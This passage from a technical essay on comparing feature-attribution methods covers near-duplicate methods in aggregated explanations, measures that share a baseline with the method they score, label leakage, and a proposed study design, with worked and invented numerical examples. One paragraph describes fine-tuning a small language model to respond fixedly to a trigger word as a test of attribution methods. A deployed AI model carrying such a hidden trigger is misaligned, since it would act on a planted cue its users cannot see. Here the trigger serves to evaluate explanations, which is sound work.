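*Deviation Ratings* (2025) values this property because evaluators can include all their data without first removing overlapping tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may use only a few tasks and that evaluators can't give a task more weight by including it more often. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that Nash averaging takes control away from the user and works best with diverse tasks and competitors, but the methods listed in attribution benchmarks aren't very diverse.

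### Duplicates in a combined explanation

When analysts combine several attributions into one, the methods become the voters and the features become the candidates. Independence of clones doesn't stop near-duplicate methods from distorting the result, because it protects only against duplicate candidates.

If a combined explanation averages LIME, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP equally, the four related gradient-based methods have 80% of the weight. Suppose all five methods estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of 1. LIME's errors are independent of the others', while the errors of any two gradient-based methods have a correlation of 0.8.

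| Combination | Error variance |
| --- | --- |
| Any one method | 1.00 |
| LIME and integrated gradients, equal weights | 0.50 |
| All five, equal weights | 0.58 |
| All five, best possible weights | 0.46 |

Adding the three other relatives to the average of LIME and integrated gradients makes it worse, because they take weight from LIME, the only method with independent errors. Even with the best weights, about 46% for LIME and 13.5% for each relative, the three extra methods reduce the variance only from 0.50 to 0.46.

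*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) considers several ways to combine attributions, including the mean, the median score of each feature, and the Kemeny–Young rule. This rule picks the order of features with the smallest total Kendall distance from the methods' own orders.

The median and the Kemeny–Young rule give duplicates even more influence than the mean does, since LIME still has a fifth of the weight in the mean. If the four related methods give a feature the same score, that score is the median, whatever score LIME gives it. If they rank the features in the same order, the Kemeny–Young rule returns that order.

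Bhatt and colleagues prove that the error of the mean explanation is at most the average error of its members. Their conclusion that combining explanations does better than using a single one doesn't follow from this. If one method has an error of 0.1 and four copies of another each have an error of 1 in the same direction, the error of the mean is about 0.8. This is within the bound, but eight times the error of the best member.

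They also propose choosing the weights of two methods to make the result as stable as possible under small changes to the input. They minimise an upper bound on the instability, and the solution always gives one method all the weight. Duplicates then have no extra influence, but nothing is combined. One of their procedures for finding simpler explanations handles copies better, because it searches all weighted averages of the members, and an exact copy doesn't add any new ones.

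Rieger and Hansen proposed two rules for combining explanations in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019). AGG-Mean averages the methods' scores with equal weight. AGG-Var divides each feature's average by the standard deviation of its scores across methods, so features on which the methods disagree count for less.

Near-duplicate methods can inflate a feature's AGG-Var score by making agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose LIME scores a feature 0.2 and integrated gradients scores it 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so AGG-Var gives about 1.67. Adding three near-duplicates of integrated gradients that also score the feature 0.8 raises the mean to 0.68 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.24, so AGG-Var gives 2.83. The duplicates raise the feature's score by 36% under AGG-Mean and by 70% under AGG-Var, although the gap between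 LIME's score and the others is unchanged.

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) examines attacks that alter an image to change its explanation. Attacks on guided backpropagation had much less effect on LRP. An average of LRP, guided backpropagation and the gradient kept the original explanation better than any single method did, even when the attacker knew about the averaging. This defence depends on averaging methods that an attacker can't fool together. In a ReLU network, gradient × input and basic LRP are the same calculation, so averaging them would offer no protection.

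**Fitted weights.** Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, do allow for correlated members, although they present their method as a way to improve quality. For each prediction, they choose the weights $\omega$ that minimise

$$\omega^\top M \omega, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1,$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the average product of the errors of methods $i$ and $j$ on a chosen quality measure. The diagonal of $M$ contains each method's own squared error, and the other entries are large for methods that make the same errors. An exact copy can't gain influence, because only the total weight of the copies affects the result. The best weights in the example above, 46% for LIME and 13.5% for each relative, are the solution for that case.

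They also prove that a combination's error is the weighted average of its members' errors minus a term for how much the members differ. For identical members that term is zero, so combining them does not reduce the error. Fitting the weights requires samples, but going from 5 to 50 methods raises their bound on the loss from estimated weights by only about 15% at a confidence level of 95%.

Decker and colleagues tested combinations of gradient-based methods on five image networks. They measured average sensitivity, which is how much an attribution changes on average when the input changes slightly. Lower values are better.

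| Network | Best single method | Equal average | Weights fitted to sensitivity | Weights fitted to faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.644 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.792 |
| MLPMixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.696 |

The equal average beat the best single method on only one of the five networks. The weights fitted to sensitivity did best on all five, as expected, because the table measures sensitivity, which they minimise. The weights fitted to faithfulness did worse than the equal average on four networks.

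The matrix $M$ contains only the errors that the chosen measure can detect. Suppose all the methods compare the loan applicant with the empty applicant, and the measure also removes features by setting them to zero. If the empty applicant is a bad baseline, the measure won't detect the error that the methods share, and no choice of weights will correct it.

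## What if the measure shares computation with the method?

A faithfulness measure that removes features by setting them to zero favours methods that use a zero baseline, because both perform the same operation.

The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 at the input (2, 3). Occlusion to zero lowers the output by 2 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_2$ first. Occlusion to the baseline (0, 2.5) lowers the output by 2 for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. In a deletion test, a lower average output is better.

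| Order of removal | Test with baseline (0, 0) | Test with baseline (0, 2.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ (occlusion to zero) | 5, 2, 0; average **2.33** | 5, 4.5, 2.5; average 4.00 |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ (occlusion to (0, 2.5)) | 5, 3, 0; average 2.67 | 5, 3, 2.5; average **3.50** |

Each method scores better than the other on the test that uses its own baseline. The two methods are the same algorithm with different settings, and both calculate their contributions exactly, but a paper that reported only one of the tests would show one method beating the other.

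When a model is a sum of separate effects like this one, no other method can score better than the one that uses the test's baseline, because removing the features with the largest drops first always gives the lowest average. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign features the same drops on such a model, so they get the same advantage from sharing the test's baseline.

Some measures compute nearly the same thing as one of the methods being compared, so that method gets a perfect score on almost any model. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses a score that replaces one feature at a time and correlates the sizes of the resulting changes in output with the attributions. Those changes are an occlusion attribution, so occlusion with the same replacement rule and unsigned scores has a correlation of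 exactly 1, unless all the changes are equal.

Such a score can't reveal occlusion's mistakes. Suppose the model is $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2x_3$, every feature is 1, and the baseline is zero. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.2), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The one-at-a-time score is 1 for occlusion and −1 for Shapley, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ together account for 1 of the 1.2 in the output.

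A full deletion curve does better here. The average output along the curve is 0.65 for the Shapley order and 0.80 for the occlusion order, so occlusion scores worse even with a matching baseline. But a deletion curve also favors a particular method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that a brute-force search could find the order with the best score, and that this order would itself be a valid explanation, related to occlusion.

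### Forty versions of one test

Researchers who work with images call the deletion test *pixel flipping*. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much its results depend on the way the test removes features. They built 40 versions of the test from four numbers of image regions (25 to 5,000), two differently trained ResNet50 classifiers, and five ways to fill a removed region:

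- the average colour of the dataset;
- the matching part of a random training image;
- a colour taken from the same image;
- cv2, a simple routine that paints over the region using the surrounding pixels;
- a diffusion model, which generates a realistic replacement.

Blücher and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images to rank six gradient and backward methods, along with a random ordering. The 40 versions of the test produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential regions first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. For example, with the most influential regions removed first, integrated gradients beat both LRP and the plain gradient under the training-image fill but lost to both under the diffusion fill. They warn that someone could promote any method by choosing the version in which it does best.

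The fill limits how far a method can outperform random removal. If a fill leaves the image recognisable, the classifier stays confident even when the test removes regions at random. A good method can then push the most-influential-first curve far below the random one, but it can't raise the least-influential-first curve much above it. With an unrealistic fill, the reverse is true. If $R$ is the area under the random curve, the largest possible gains over random are $R$ for the most-influential-first curve and $1 - R$ for the least-influential-first curve.

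Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two gains to get the area between the two curves, which they call the *symmetric relevance gain*. Its maximum is 1 for any fill. With this measure, the 40 versions produced just 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two one-sided gains.

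The symmetric measure makes scores comparable across fills, but it doesn't remove the advantage a method gets from sharing a baseline with the test. In the two-feature example, the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, and each scores higher on the test that uses its own baseline. Occlusion to zero has a gain of 0.33 and the other method −0.33 when the test's baseline is zero, and the gains are −0.5 and 0.5 when it is (0, 2.5). The drop to 7 rankings is little evidence against this advantage, because none of the six ranked methods fills in regions the way the tests do.

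In a separate experiment, Blücher and colleagues varied the fill in both the attribution method and the test. They computed Shapley values for 25 regions per image with four of the fills, then scored each version under tests with the same four. The table shows how far each version scored below the one whose fill matched the test, in thousandths of the symmetric gain.

| Fill used for the Shapley values | Test: average colour | Test: training image | Test: colour from image | Test: cv2 |
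| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training image | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Colour from image | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| cv2 | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

The matching fill came first in three of the four tests and narrowly lost the other. Whether matching matters depends on the fills. Using training images instead of the average colour makes almost no difference in the first test, while a mismatched fill worsens the score by at least 0.048 in the cv2 test.

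Blücher and colleagues use the cv2 test for their main comparison of methods. Shapley values score 0.47 when computed with the cv2 fill and 0.40 with the average colour, while LRP scores 0.35. Matching the test's fill therefore accounts for 0.07 of the best Shapley version's 0.12 lead over LRP. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that the average-colour version still beats LRP. They seem right about the ranking, but even that version runs the classifier on images with some of the same 25 regions removed, as the test does, and LRP never uses such images.

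Matching isn't enough to win, however. PredDiff, which occludes one region at a time, scored 0.33 with the matching cv2 fill, slightly below LRP.

Blücher and colleagues also compared the methods using the diffusion fill, which required too much computation to use for the Shapley values, so no method used the same fill as the test. Shapley values scored 0.22 with the training-image fill and 0.20 with the average colour, against 0.21 for LRP. The lead had practically disappeared, but this comparison used the one-sided gain, so the change of measure may be part of the reason.

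Overlap is harder to diagnose when a method and a measure change together. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modifies RISE, a method that scores pixels by running the model on randomly masked images. On a ResNet50, the new version, RISE+, improved the ordinary deletion score by 14% and a modified score, Deletion+, by 25%. On a VGG16, the improvements were 7% and 16%. Deletion+ may be the more accurate measure, or it may reward a correction that it shares with RISE+, and the scores alone cannot show which.

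### When the reference answer is an attribution

Some benchmarks compare attributions with a reference answer instead of removing features. Shared computation is easy to miss in these benchmarks because the reference may be the output of another attribution method.

GT-Shapley, one of the measures Liu and colleagues use, is the correlation between a method's scores and the exact Shapley values. Calculating these values requires the model's expected output for every subset of known features, which is usually impossible to calculate on real data. They generate the data themselves, so they know the conditional distributions and can calculate the values. The scores below are for a neural network trained on data in which every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5. *Monotonicity* checks whether adding features in order of importance changes the output by smaller and smaller amounts.

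| Method | GT-Shapley | Monotonicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAPR | **0.930** | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.517 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | **0.562** |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.525 |

SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features, estimates conditional Shapley values, the same quantity as the reference. Standard SHAP treats the features as independent, so it would lose points even with unlimited samples. The earlier bank model that ignores savings is an extreme case, in which a perfect interventional calculation would have a correlation of −1 with the conditional reference. The software also offers an interventional reference, which would give standard SHAP the advantage instead.

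BreakDown, which greedily picks features by their effect on the output, ranks first on monotonicity but last on the other measure. Liu and colleagues attribute its monotonicity score to the similarity between this procedure and the measure. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. BreakDown beats random scores by only 0.037, and on simulated wine data it had the lowest monotonicity of all the methods, below random scores.

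Other researchers have used the same reference for methods that don't estimate Shapley values. *IG2* (2024), which proposes a gradient method with a different path, includes GT-Shapley among its five measures. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the credit differently on a model such as $x_1^2x_2$, so even an exact calculation of integrated gradients would count as wrong against a Shapley reference. Liu and colleagues mostly generate outcomes as sums of separate effects, where this difference should be small, but it would lower the scores of path methods on a benchmark with interactions.

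*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) generates synthetic classifiers designed to be transparent enough that the correct explanation is known. Koenen and Wright describe this reference explanation as the analytic gradient and object that gradients are unsuitable for judging methods that divide the model's output among the input features.

In the earlier model of future capital, the gradient is higher for the investment that contributes less. If the gradient is the reference, the gradient and SmoothGrad score perfectly because they compute the reference. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is marked wrong, even though it correctly ranks the larger contribution first. The same objection applies to a reference made of contributions, which would mark the gradient wrong for correctly reporting sensitivity.

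References can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to overlap. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows that importance scores taken from the process that generated the data can disagree with what the trained model learned. When they do, a method that describes the model correctly gets a worse score because of the model's error. GT-Shapley avoids this because Liu and colleagues compute it from the trained model.

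*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, and that nobody has proved that they capture what an explanation needs. If so, a high GT-Shapley score shows that a method approximates Shapley values well, but not that its explanations are good.

### Explanations that leak the label

A method can also get an inflated score because it is given the class to explain. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) study *class-dependent* methods, whose attributions depend on which class they explain. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are all class-dependent.

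The test keeps only the top-scoring features and uses a second model, trained on randomly masked inputs, to predict the true label from them. An attribution method that explains the true label gives low scores to evidence against that label, so the test drops that evidence. For example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to the hospital based on the full hospital note. Removing "denies" from the statement that the patient denies chest pain raises this to 80%.

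Suppose that 55% of such patients return. For those who don't, an explanation of the true outcome drops "chest pain" instead, which lowers the predicted chance of return to 30%. The score is the average log-likelihood of the true outcome, and values closer to zero are better.

| What the second model gets | Predicted chance of return, patients who return | Predicted chance of return, patients who don't | Average log-likelihood |
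| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole note | 55% | 55% | −0.69 |
| Top features for the true outcome | 80% | 30% | **−0.28** |
| Top features for the predicted outcome | 80% | 80% | −0.85 |

Part of the note seems to predict the outcome better than the whole note does, because the choice of which words to keep reveals the outcome. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen with class-dependent methods and report that it does happen with popular ones on clinical data. They also prove that it can't happen on average if the method never has access to the true label. Explaining the predicted class therefore removes the inflated score, but as the last row shows, the explanation can still make that class look more likely than it is.

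Leakage differs from overlap in that it requires no shared baseline or algorithm, and evaluators can prevent it by withholding the true label. But the remedy that Jethani and colleagues prefer does involve overlap. They propose methods such as SHAP-KL, which favour features that keep the predicted probabilities of all classes close to those from the full input, and they prove that the best possible method under their test is of this kind. SHAP-KL is thus designed around nearly the same criterion as the test. That is a sensible choice for a doctor who will read only the highlighted words and needs a probability that does not mislead, but a win on this test is weaker evidence of a method's value for any other use.

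### When a matched measure is fair

One reply is that a measure *should* match the method, because a method should be tested on the question it is meant to answer. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, since each has a meaning only relative to its own assumptions. If someone wants to know how the input (2, 3) differs from a typical case at (0, 2.5), occlusion to (0, 2.5) deserves to win the comparison, because it answers that question and occlusion to zero doesn't.

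The reply holds if the user's question determines the measure. Liu and colleagues recommend GT-Shapley for methods that explicitly try to approximate Shapley values, and the one-at-a-time score for finding which features would change the output on their own. But if a researcher picks a baseline for a new method and then reuses it in the test without a separate reason, the reply fails, because the result wouldn't show whether the baseline was a good one.

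A matched test is also worth running only if the method could fail it. SHAPR has to estimate how the features depend on one another and could have done so badly, so its 0.930 is evidence about the quality of its estimates. Occlusion's correlation of 1 with its own drops in output isn't evidence, because occlusion couldn't have scored lower.

Finally, a matched measure can rank only methods meant to compute the quantity it measures. SHAPR's lead over SHAP is a good reason to prefer it for estimating conditional Shapley values, but not for explaining a loan denial, where Liu and colleagues themselves recommend the interventional rule. Benchmarks that rank gradients, path methods and Shapley estimators on one list can't match all of them, so some methods will lose points for computing a different quantity.

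## How should a comparative study be designed?

Most of the distortions described so far come from the choice of methods and settings, which researchers make before they have any results. They can avoid many of these distortions by making their choices in a fixed order and writing them down.

### The steps and the reason for each

1. **State the purpose and what counts as one entry.** The same two methods can be two entries in a speed test and one in a survey of agreement, so every later step depends on this decision.

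2. **Tabulate each method's target quantity, baseline, masking rule and code source.** Rows that match in everything but the name probably describe one method. The code source matters because methods from the same library can share bugs.

3. **Measure self-agreement.** Run every method that uses random numbers at least twice on the same trained model and the same predictions. The result limits how well the method can agree with any other. Retraining the model with a new seed is a different test, because it changes the model being explained.

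4. **Test whether each variant converges to its parent as the sampling budget grows.** If it does, the two share a target and the gap between them is noise. If agreement levels off below 1, more samples won't close the gap.

5. **Fix the families before seeing the results.** Use proofs where they exist and a pilot dataset where they don't, and keep the pilot out of the final results. Researchers who group methods afterwards can pick the grouping that gives the answer they prefer.

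6. **Report agreement within families and between families separately.** Agreement within a family mostly reflects sampling error and approximations. Agreement between families shows whether different calculations give the same answer.

7. **Weight by family.** Average within each family first, so that a family has the same influence whether it has one member or five.

8. **Repeat the ranking with each family left out, and again with a deliberate duplicate added.** If the winner changes, the ranking depends on the list. The duplicate should be slightly worse than the original, such as integrated gradients with fewer steps, because weak copies distort mean ranks the most.

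9. **Include models with known answers.** On other models, nobody can tell whether two methods agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake.

### Testing whether a variant converges

The convergence test in step 4 needs several budgets, because a single correlation can't separate noise from a difference in target. Suppose a variant's scores equal its parent's scores plus independent noise with variance $N/m$, where $m$ is the number of samples. If the parent's scores have variance $V$ across features, the correlation $\rho$ between the two methods satisfies

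$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1 = \frac{N}{V}\cdot\frac{1}{m}.$$

A plot of the left side against $1/m$ is then a straight line that reaches zero as $m$ grows. If the variant estimates something else, the line levels off above zero. For $N/V = 5$, the correlations with the parent would be as follows.

| Samples | Same target | Different target, exact scores correlated at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
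| 50 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With only five samples, a correlation of 0.57 could mean that the variant is noisier than expected. The values at 50 and 500 samples rule that out.

Deterministic methods that approximate an integral need a similar check. In a sample report by Sarpong and Commey, the user runs integrated gradients with 200 steps and confirms that the scores are within 1% of those from 2,000 steps.

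### Choosing models with known answers

The known answers should match the question the study is meant to resolve. Lee and colleagues obtained the correct attributions in XAI-Units by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so those answers are suitable for testing methods that measure contributions but not methods that measure sensitivity.

A study needs both easy and hard models. Six of the seven methods had no error on Lee and colleagues' handmade networks that compute a weighted sum, and the other had an error of 0.005. This test can expose bugs but can't rank the methods.

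Testing on harder models can show which methods fail together. On the handmade networks where some features cancel others, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all had an average error of 0.175. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cancellation reduces the gradients in the hidden layers to zero, which affects all three methods. On networks where a feature's zero value carries information, gradient × input had an error of 11.9 and the other two had no error. A study that used only the cancellation test might have wrongly treated all three as one method.

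Researchers have to correlate attribution methods' signed errors case by case to check whether they make the same mistakes, because methods with equal average errors can still make different ones.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On the cancellation task, the error fell to about 0.06 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but only to 0.11 for gradient × input, so the methods were no longer tied. Trained networks are more realistic, but their correct answers are less certain, so a study should include both kinds of network.

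For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They scored each method by how much of its attribution fell on the trigger. On the more reliable of two versions of the model, occlusion scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.04. Occlusion had an advantage because it works by removing parts of the input, and removing the trigger stops the response.

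### Why ten correlations are not ten observations

Five methods give ten pairwise correlations, and each method appears in four of them. Running LIME with too few samples therefore lowers four of the ten values at once. Of the 45 possible pairs of correlations, 30 have a method in common.

The correlations also constrain one another. If method A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. A standard error calculated as if the ten values were independent will therefore usually be too small.

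Results from the same dataset are also related, and this can matter even more. For the BiLSTM in *Order in the Court*, excluding pairs of a method and its own SHAP variant leaves 40 tau values, eight for each of five datasets, with an average of 0.43. If all 40 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.36 to 0.50.

But the averages for the five datasets are 0.66, 0.66, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.22. Treating these five averages as the observations gives an interval from 0.15 to 0.70, almost four times as wide. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about new datasets. Explaining more predictions from the same five datasets would barely narrow it.

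Researchers with more datasets can use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

- Draw datasets at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original study.
- For each dataset drawn, draw from its trained models in the same way.
- Keep all the predictions and method pairs of a drawn model together, and recalculate the family-weighted average.
- Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

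With only five datasets, a bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, so the study should also publish the result for each dataset.

Researchers should also resample whole families if they want to draw conclusions about methods outside the list. If they only make claims about the listed methods, they can keep the families fixed. When the bootstrap draws a family twice, they should discard the comparison between the two copies, because it would inflate the average agreement. Three or four families are too few to resample usefully, and leaving out one at a time is more informative.

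### The effective number of methods

Averaging $n$ methods with independent errors of equal variance divides the error variance by $n$. If the errors have an average correlation of $r$, the variance falls only to $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$ of its original value. The *effective number of methods* is the number of independent methods that would give the same reduction:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

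Five methods with a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.5$ count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent methods. Adding more methods with the same correlation cannot raise the count above $1/r$, which is 2 here.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The methods estimate the same quantity, so that "error" means the same thing for all of them.
- Their errors have the same variance.
- Each method has equal weight in the average.
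- The methods share no constant bias. A correlation doesn't register an error that is the same in every case, and averaging doesn't remove it.

The value of $r$ has to come from the methods' errors, not from their attributions.

When methods are weighted equally, adding more of them can lower the effective number of independent methods. In the earlier example of LIME and four related gradient-based methods, the average error correlation over the ten pairs is 0.48. The five therefore count as 1.71 independent methods, while LIME and integrated gradients alone would count as 2.

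The effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, not how strongly an agreement supports a conclusion.

### How climate science handles related models

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because they average projections from dozens of models that share code. The main archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), contains whatever models institutions have the resources and interest to contribute. Knutti and colleagues (2017) call the prevailing approach, which weights every model equally, "model democracy". Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, warn that duplicated code and shared data can bias the mean and variance, overstate the sample size, and create spurious correlations.

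*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways to identify related models. One is to trace their components. Boé (2018) counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that models shared, and found that sharing even one made two models' results measurably closer. Another is to compare their outputs. Knutti and colleagues (2013) built a family tree of models from simulated temperature and precipitation, and found that models close together on the tree tended to share components.

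One kind of weight used in this field depends on the distances between model outputs. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between models $i$ and $j$, and $D$ as the distance within which models count as similar, model $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp\bigl(-(d_{ij}/D)^2\bigr)}.$$

If two models are identical and far from all the others, the distance between them is 0 and the exponential is 1. Each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so together they count as one model. Two models a distance $D$ apart get 0.73 each, and at $2D$ they get 0.98 each.

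The weights fully cancel the effect of a copy only if the other models are far away. Suppose A and B are a distance $D$ apart, so each has half the total weight. Adding an exact copy of A gives A and its copy a combined share of 59%, because the copy also lowers B's weight. Fixed families avoid this problem but require a yes-or-no decision about whether A and B are related.

Such weights are sensitive to the choice of variable, metric, period and region, so Abramowitz and colleagues recommend testing them on data not used to set them. For attribution methods, this would mean choosing $D$ on some datasets and checking the weighted result on others. They also cite work by Herger and colleagues in which selecting models by performance alone, ignoring dependence, sometimes gave a worse average than selecting them at random.

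Random noise in the reference used to measure errors can make independent methods' errors look correlated. If climate observations contain as much random variation as the models, even independent models should have an error correlation of about 0.5, because every model's error is measured against the same observations. Likewise, if researchers compare five independent Shapley estimators with a reference that is as noisy as the estimators, the measured error correlation would be 0.5, and the five would seem to count as 1.67 independent estimators. A reference with 100 times each estimator's sampling budget would raise the count to 4.8.

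The analogy with climate models is limited because attribution methods often have different targets, whereas climate models all simulate the same planet and scientists can compare them with observations. A gradient and a Shapley value can therefore differ without either being wrong, and their average may not estimate anything useful.

Similar outputs are also harder to interpret. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two climate models may produce similar outputs because both match the observations closely. Many attribution methods give identical scores on a linear model, so weights based on the distances between those scores would count the methods as related even if they differ on every other model.

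Abramowitz and colleagues say that the lack of open source code makes it hard to trace the ancestry of climate models. Attribution researchers have an advantage here because many of their methods have public code and short formulas, and there are proofs of when some pairs give the same results. Researchers can therefore define most families without measuring distances, and use distances only for doubtful cases such as DeepLIFT.

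### A planned study of eight methods

Suppose a team wants to know which method best explains how a loan applicant's predicted risk differs from the average applicant's. It plans to train a ReLU network on each of 20 loan datasets. The features are standardised, so the average applicant is a vector of zeros, which all eight methods use as their baseline. The study counts target quantities. The results below are invented.

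| Method | Target quantity | Missing features | Code | Family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | Gradient at the applicant times the input | Not used | Captum | Local gradient |
| LRP-0 | The same, in a ReLU network | Not used | Captum | Local gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the straight line, times the input | Not used | Captum | Path |
| GradientSHAP | The same, with one baseline | Not used | Captum | Path |
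| DeepLIFT | Layer-by-layer approximation of the same | Not used | Captum | Path |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley value | Set to the average | SHAP library | Shapley |
| Permutation sampling | Shapley value | Set to the average | Captum | Shapley |
| LIME | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit | Set to the average | Captum | LIME |

The two Shapley estimators come from different libraries, so their agreement also checks the code.

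The team uses three pilot datasets to decide which methods belong to the same family. GradientSHAP passes the convergence test against integrated gradients. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling each have a self-agreement of 0.95 and agree with each other at 0.95, which is as high as their noise allows. DeepLIFT is a judgement call, and the team decided in advance to merge it with integrated gradients if their tau was above 0.95. Their tau is 0.96, so the team merges them.

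On the 20 main datasets, the average tau values are as follows. The diagonal shows agreement within each family.

| | Local gradient | Path | Shapley | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Path | | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Shapley | | | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| LIME | | | | – |

The six values between families average 0.58. A plain average over all 28 pairs of methods would have been 0.67.

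The team ranks the methods with a deletion test that replaces features with their averages, because the bank's question is about the average applicant. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP rank highest. The table shows how often each of the other methods beats them.

| Rival | Beats integrated gradients | Beats KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 20% | 20% |
| LRP-0 | 20% | 20% |
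| Integrated gradients | – | 45% |
| GradientSHAP | 10% | 40% |
| DeepLIFT | 20% | 40% |
| KernelSHAP | 55% | – |
| Permutation sampling | 50% | 25% |
| LIME | 25% | 20% |

A method's ordinary mean rank is 1 plus the sum of its column. To calculate its *family-weighted rank*, the team leaves out other methods in the same family, averages the percentages within each remaining family, and adds 1 to the sum of those averages. KernelSHAP's family-weighted rank is 1 + 0.20 + (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3 + 0.20 = 1.82.

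The team also adds a weak copy of each leading method. Neither copy ever beats its original, but the copy of integrated gradients beats KernelSHAP on 40% of the datasets, and the copy of KernelSHAP beats integrated gradients on 50%.

| Ranking | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rank, eight methods | **3.00** | 3.10 |
| With a weak copy of integrated gradients | **3.00** | 3.50 |
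| With a weak copy of KernelSHAP | 3.50 | **3.10** |
| Family-weighted rank | 1.98 | **1.82** |
| With a weak copy of integrated gradients | 1.98 | **1.81** |
| With a weak copy of KernelSHAP | 1.97 | **1.82** |
| Without the local-gradient family | 1.78 | **1.62** |
| Without LIME | 1.73 | **1.62** |

The ordinary ranking has a different winner depending on which copy the team adds, while the family-weighted ranking always puts KernelSHAP first. (Leaving out the path or Shapley family would remove one of the two leaders.)

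KernelSHAP beats integrated gradients on 11 of 20 datasets, but a sign test gives a p-value of 0.82, so the result doesn't show that KernelSHAP is better. The team should report a tie and choose between the two methods on other grounds, such as speed.

The team then runs all eight methods on handmade networks whose correct attributions are known. It uses weighted sums to check the code and networks with cancelling features to check for shared errors. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the local-gradient and path families will both fail when features cancel. If they do, their agreement of 0.60 only weakly supports a finding whenever features might cancel.

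The results don't include an effective number for the eight methods. The four families estimate different quantities, so there is no single set of errors to correlate.

### The existing checklist and protocol

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions.

| Items | What researchers report |
| --- | --- |
| R1–R3 | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
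| R4–R7 | The value function or perturbations; the path or sampling design; the axioms satisfied; the sampling budget, seeds and uncertainty |
| R8–R10 | A check that the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known failure modes |

The checklist covers nearly everything in step 2 and the sampling error in step 3. It also includes useful items that the nine steps leave out. The randomisation check in R8 can detect a method whose output depends little on the trained model. R2 requires researchers to say whether they display signed or absolute scores, a choice that can change a ranking even when two methods compute the same thing.

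But the checklist describes one method at a time. Under R6, researchers should cite known equivalences between methods, but no item covers what to do about them. Two nearly identical methods could both pass all ten items and still be counted separately in an average.

Sarpong and Commey also give a four-step protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
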